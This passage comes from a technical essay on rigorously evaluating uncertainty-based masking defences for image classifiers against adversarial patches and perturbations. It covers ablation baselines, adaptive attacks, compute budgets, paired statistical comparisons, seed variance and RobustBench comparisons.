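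An attacker who knows the defence could keep the patch's divergence within the range found in clean images and train the patch to survive the transformations. Choosing the transformations at random adds little protection, since three transformations allow only 15 ordered selections per token if their settings are fixed, and the attacker can average over them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried such an attack and say it lowered accuracy by no more than 15% from the clean baseline, but they don't report the patch size, the number of steps or the individual results. Accuracy on ImageNet would then be at least 65% if they mean percentage points, or 68% if they mean a relative drop. PatchCleanser guarantees 59.0% accuracy against every patch covering 3% of the image, which is slightly smaller than a 40 × 40 patch.

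They don't report a test with decoys. A 40 × 40 patch overlaps at least nine tiles, so an attacker could make a few of them extremely unusual and put the harmful pattern in the rest. If the defence transforms only a fixed number of tokens, it could transform only the decoys and leave the harmful pattern intact.

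## Baselines that show what a mask contributes

No proof covers a defence that hides the regions where a classifier is uncertain, because those regions need not contain the altered pixels. Only experiments can show whether it works. Even a large gain in robust accuracy could have causes other than the use of uncertainty, such as the number of pixels hidden, their grouping into connected patches, any tendency to hide the same part of most photographs, changes in the defence's behaviour between queries, or any training on incomplete images.

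### Six versions of one defence

Suppose that the defence divides a CIFAR-10 image into 64 cells of 4 × 4 pixels. Ten sampled networks supply an uncertainty score for every cell, and a random draw that favours high scores picks 16 cells to black out. The mask belongs to the defender, so high accuracy under attack counts as success. A tester would compare six versions:

| Version | What the classifier receives |
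|---|---|
| No mask | The whole image |
| Random | The image under an uncertainty mask that the tester has flipped and shifted at random |
| Moved | The image under an uncertainty mask made for another image |
| Frozen | The image under its own uncertainty mask, with the same random numbers on every query |
| Averaged | Many copies under different uncertainty masks, whose predictions the system averages |
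| Full | The image under a fresh uncertainty mask on every query |

Comparing the random mask with no mask shows the effect of hiding a quarter of the image in patches of this shape. If the uncertainty mask does no better than the random one, the uncertainty scores are unnecessary. Shifting a real uncertainty mask makes a fairer control than picking 16 cells independently, because uncertain cells probably form clumps, which can hide a whole object, and independently picked cells would be scattered.

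The moved mask tests whether the benefit comes only from the mask's typical position. Photographers usually put the subject near the centre, so uncertainty masks may cluster there too. The moved mask should come from another image, because a random shift would destroy this pattern. If the full version beats the random mask but not the moved one, the uncertainty scores only reflect where objects usually are.

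Moving masks between images can also reveal whether the masks leak the class. The mask for a ship may have a ship's outline, and a classifier trained with such masks could learn to recognise the outline instead of the visible pixels. To measure this, the tester moves masks between images of the same class, then between images of different classes.

Freezing a mask's random numbers removes its unpredictability, as in the tests by Lucas and colleagues. If the attacker doesn't know the frozen numbers, frozen and fresh masks have the same expected accuracy on a single attempt, because both come from random draws. Any further loss of accuracy under attack therefore comes from the attacker knowing the draw. One draw may be unusually lucky, so the tester should repeat the comparison with several seeds.

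The averaged version shows how much voting among many masked copies of an image adds. Averaging can help with any kind of mask, so this version needs its own control, which averages over moved masks.

Comparing a frozen uncertainty mask with a frozen moved mask is the most useful way to isolate the effect of uncertainty itself. Both masks hide the same amount, and because neither is random, the tester can attack them without averaging over draws.

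The six versions do not rule out the possibility that the mask helps because it is adapted to the image, regardless of which quantity is used to rank the cells. Edges, or the loss gradient of a single network, might pick out much the same cells. A seventh version should therefore rank cells by a single network's loss gradient and hide the same number. There would be evidence that disagreement between sampled networks is useful only if the mask based on it outperformed this version.

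### Masks in training and masks in use

A mask can change the network during training, the image at test time, or both. Xu and colleagues found that training with random masks made a network much easier to attack when nothing was masked at test time, so one of these effects can strengthen the defence while the other weakens it.

Separating a mask's effect during training from its effect at test time takes two comparisons. In the first, the tester trains networks with no mask, random masks, moved masks and uncertainty masks, then tests them all on whole images, so any difference comes from training. In the second, the tester uses only the network trained on random masks and applies each kind of mask at test time. This slightly favours the random mask, because the network was trained on it, so a lead for the uncertainty mask would be more convincing.

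In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (August 2026) trained small networks on a graphics processor running below its normal voltage, which causes occasional arithmetic errors. They then ran the finished networks at normal voltage, where the output is deterministic, so any gain in robustness had to come from training rather than from unpredictability at test time. Under hundred-step PGD, the networks trained at low voltage were more accurate than those trained at normal voltage, both with and without adversarial training.

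The study does not rule out other explanations. Omidi and colleagues attacked only with PGD, and the gain was noticeably smaller on MobileNetV3, the deepest of their three networks. They matched the random seeds, but arithmetic errors soon make two training runs with the same seed diverge, so the difference within a single matched pair still includes most of the variation between seeds. In the adversarial runs, the low voltage also affected the attacks used for training. A control that adds artificial noise of the same size at normal voltage would serve the same purpose as the random mask.

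Every mask comparison should be run with both ordinary and adversarial training. Four kinds of training mask then require eight networks, or forty with five seeds each. The attack used in adversarial training must pass through the mask, or the network learns to resist attacks on a system other than the one that will be deployed. A gain that appears only without adversarial training suggests that the mask is a partial substitute for it. In contrast, the learned pruning of Madaan and colleagues helped only with adversarial training.

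Adversarial training may also make uncertainty scores less reliable. Sournac and colleagues compared many training methods using the same architectures and data augmentation, and found that several raised accuracy under attack but made errors harder to detect from uncertainty scores. If an uncertainty mask stops helping after adversarial training, the scores may have become worse, or the network may no longer need the mask. Testers can distinguish these cases by checking in each network whether covering the highest-scoring cells corrects more errors than covering other cells.

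### Giving every version a fair attack

Each version needs its own adaptive attack, with the same perturbation budget and at least the same computation. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measure computation by adding up the forward and backward passes through the target. By this count, 100 PGD steps against the unmasked network take 200 passes. Suppose the full defence samples ten new networks for every mask and the attacker averages over 20 masks per step. Each mask then requires running eleven networks, so 100 steps take 44,000 passes. A cap of 1,000 passes for every version would allow 500 steps against the unmasked network but only two against the full defence.

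Equal computation is therefore a minimum. The tester should keep increasing it for each version until accuracy stops falling, and publish the curve of accuracy against computation. The computation needed varies a lot between defences. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) retested several defences with a stronger AutoAttack, which doubled the steps of its PGD attacks from 100 to 200 and used up to ten random starts instead of one. Most results barely changed, but SODEF's accuracy fell by about nine points.

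Differences in attack code can bias a comparison too. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and that attacks do not all run within the same computational limits. Using one implementation for all versions at least means that the same faults are present in every test, though a fault may still weaken the attack on one version more than on another.

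The attack on an uncertainty mask must also include the part of the system that makes the mask. Let $m(x)$ be the mask, with 1 for a hidden pixel, so that the classifier receives $z = (1-m(x))\odot x$. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = (1-m_i)\,g_i \;-\; \sum_j g_j\,x_j\,\frac{\partial m_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The first term changes the visible pixels, and the second changes which pixels are visible, so that the defence keeps altered cells in view or hides the object. The second term is zero for random and moved masks because they do not depend on the received image. If a tester treats every mask as fixed, the attack is complete for these controls but incomplete for the uncertainty mask, which will therefore appear to perform better.

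Because the mask contains only zeros and ones, the attacker needs a smooth approximation of it to compute the second term. The attacker should also try to lower the scores of altered cells directly, without using the classifier's loss. The tester should then test the images made against each version on all the others, and count an image as correctly classified only if no attack succeeds. This matters for activation pruning, where images made against the unpruned network did more damage than a direct attack.

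The comparison should cover several perturbation budgets. Scionis and colleagues ranked ten ImageNet models and found that changing the $\ell_\infty$ budget moved each one by at least two places. The best mask at 4/255 might therefore not be the best at 8/255.

### How many images and how many seeds

Suppose that a defence classifies a share $p$ of $n$ attacked images correctly. The 95% interval for its robust accuracy is about

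$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 3.1 points on 1,000 images, the number Scionis and colleagues use, and about one point on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. If two versions were each tested on a separate sample of 1,000 images, the interval for the difference between them would be plus or minus 4.4 points, which is wider than most of the gains masks have achieved under strong attacks.

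Testing both versions on the same images gives a more precise comparison, because many images are easy for both versions or hopeless for both, and these drop out of the difference. Here is an invented result for 1,000 images:

| | Moved mask right | Moved mask wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertainty mask right** | 470 | 50 |
| **Uncertainty mask wrong** | 20 | 460 |

The uncertainty mask scores 52% and the moved mask 49%. If $b$ is the share of images that only the first gets right and $c$ the share that only the second does, the interval for the difference is

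$$(b-c) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which gives 3.0 ± 1.6 points. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give 3.0 ± 4.4 and could not rule out zero. The benefit depends on how often the versions agree. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about half the images and pairing would gain nothing.

Random draws add a complication. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a stochastic classifier gets image $i$ right on one draw. If the tester classifies each of $n$ images $R$ times, the variance of the measured accuracy is

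$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nR}.$$

Extra draws shrink only the second term. Suppose a test uses 1,000 images, half with $p_i = 0.8$ and half with $p_i = 0.2$. Taking ten draws per image instead of one narrows the interval from ±3.1 points to ±2.0, and more draws cannot bring it below about ±1.9. Treating the 10,000 answers as independent would wrongly give an interval of ±1 point.

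These intervals describe one trained network, and retraining with another seed gives a different network. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) trained networks with four methods, three times each, and tested them against attacks that change at most 20 pixels. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 to 0.7 points. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points over four runs.

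The 0.20-point spread across the four runs is much smaller than the one-point sampling error because all four used the same test images. The spread measures variation from retraining, while the sampling error measures variation from the choice of images, so neither can replace the other. The method leads one published rival by 0.35 points. If the rival also had four runs with the same spread, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 0.35 points either way, so the lead is about as large as seeds alone could plausibly produce.

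In the same work, fast adversarial training without the paper's safeguard suffered catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks, in half of its runs. Comparing versions with only one seed each could therefore have been misleading, showing an enormous effect in either direction.

For the mask experiment, the tester can train the versions in pairs that share a seed and use the spread of the differences within pairs to estimate the uncertainty. With five pairs and a standard deviation of 0.7 points among the differences, the 95% interval for the mean difference is plus or minus 0.9 points. The tester should also choose the main comparison in advance. Six versions under two kinds of training give twelve results and 66 possible comparisons, and about three of these would look significant at the 5% level by chance even if no mask had any effect.

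### The strongest deterministic networks on RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, admit only networks with useful gradients, a fully deterministic forward pass and no optimisation loop at test time. A defence with fresh random masks does not qualify, though one with a frozen mask could. These were the leaders in the tables of May 2026:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
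| Budget ($\ell_\infty$) | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Network | WideResNet-94-16 | Swin-L, a large transformer |
| Parameters | about 365 million | about 197 million |
| Clean accuracy | 93.68% | 78.62% |
| Robust accuracy | 73.71% | 59.68% |
| First published | 2024 | December 2023 |

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the leading CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. On ImageNet, Bunzel counts 29 of 30 listed models as using no extra data. Bunzel also points out that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so there may be better models than the ones leading it.

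MIMIR, the ImageNet leader, uses masks in training, where the network learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. It leads the next model by 0.12 percentage points, or six images out of 5,000, and the two models also differ in ways unrelated to masks.

The 75.28% that Bunzel lists for the most robust CIFAR-10 model belongs to a network with an add-on called MeanSparse. This changes the activation functions of a finished network to suppress small variations of each feature around its mean, so it acts rather like a deterministic mask on activations. Bunzel's figure is for AutoAttack. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and aims to show the best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest that any attack has found, and its tables put the same network at 73.10%. The unmodified networks are on the leaderboard too, which allows a matched comparison:

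| Dataset and budget | Unmodified network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, RobustBench tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse adds 1.6 to 2.6 points. In the tables it is 0.4 to 0.6 points behind the unmodified networks in all four cases, presumably because stronger attacks lowered its scores. The unmodified networks may not have faced those attacks, so the small deficits do not prove that MeanSparse does harm, but there is no longer evidence of a gain. Even a comparison with a perfectly matched baseline can mislead if the attack is better suited to one version than the other.

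### Small baselines and the leader

Researchers usually test masks on small networks with old training methods, which leave a lot of room for improvement. RobustBench lists a PreActResNet-18, trained with a fast method from 2020, at 43.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A 2021 method that added 100 million generated images brought the same architecture to 58.50% without a mask. With the same method and data, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%.

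A mask that adds five points to the weakest of these networks may be correcting errors that more data or a larger network would also correct. If so, its gain will shrink or disappear on a stronger network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99 points from an add-on to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The experiment is otherwise well designed, because it compares the same network with and without the add-on under three kinds of adversarial training, but it does not show that the add-on would help a network at 70%.

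There is also less room to improve when robust accuracy is already high. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, because even people find that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. A rise from 50% to 55% closes an eighth of the gap to that limit, while from 73.71% a rise of two points does the same. Bartoldson and colleagues gained one point just by splitting the same amount of computation differently between network size and training data, with a network a third as large.

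Comparing a masked network only with the leader would not isolate the mask's effect either. If a masked ResNet-18 scores 55%, the gap of almost 19 points to the leader reflects size, data and computation, and the mask might still be useful. If a masked network beats the leader, the reason may be longer training or better data. To isolate the mask's effect, the masked network has to be compared with an unmasked one that has the same architecture, data, number of training steps and rule for choosing the final version. If the masked network gets extra fine-tuning, the unmasked one needs the same amount.

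Running all forty networks at the leader's scale would take more than 4 × 10²² operations. It is more practical to run the full design on a PreActResNet-18 trained with generated images, whose unmasked baseline is already near 58%. The tester can then compare only uncertainty masks and moved masks on two or three larger networks to see whether the gain shrinks with network size.
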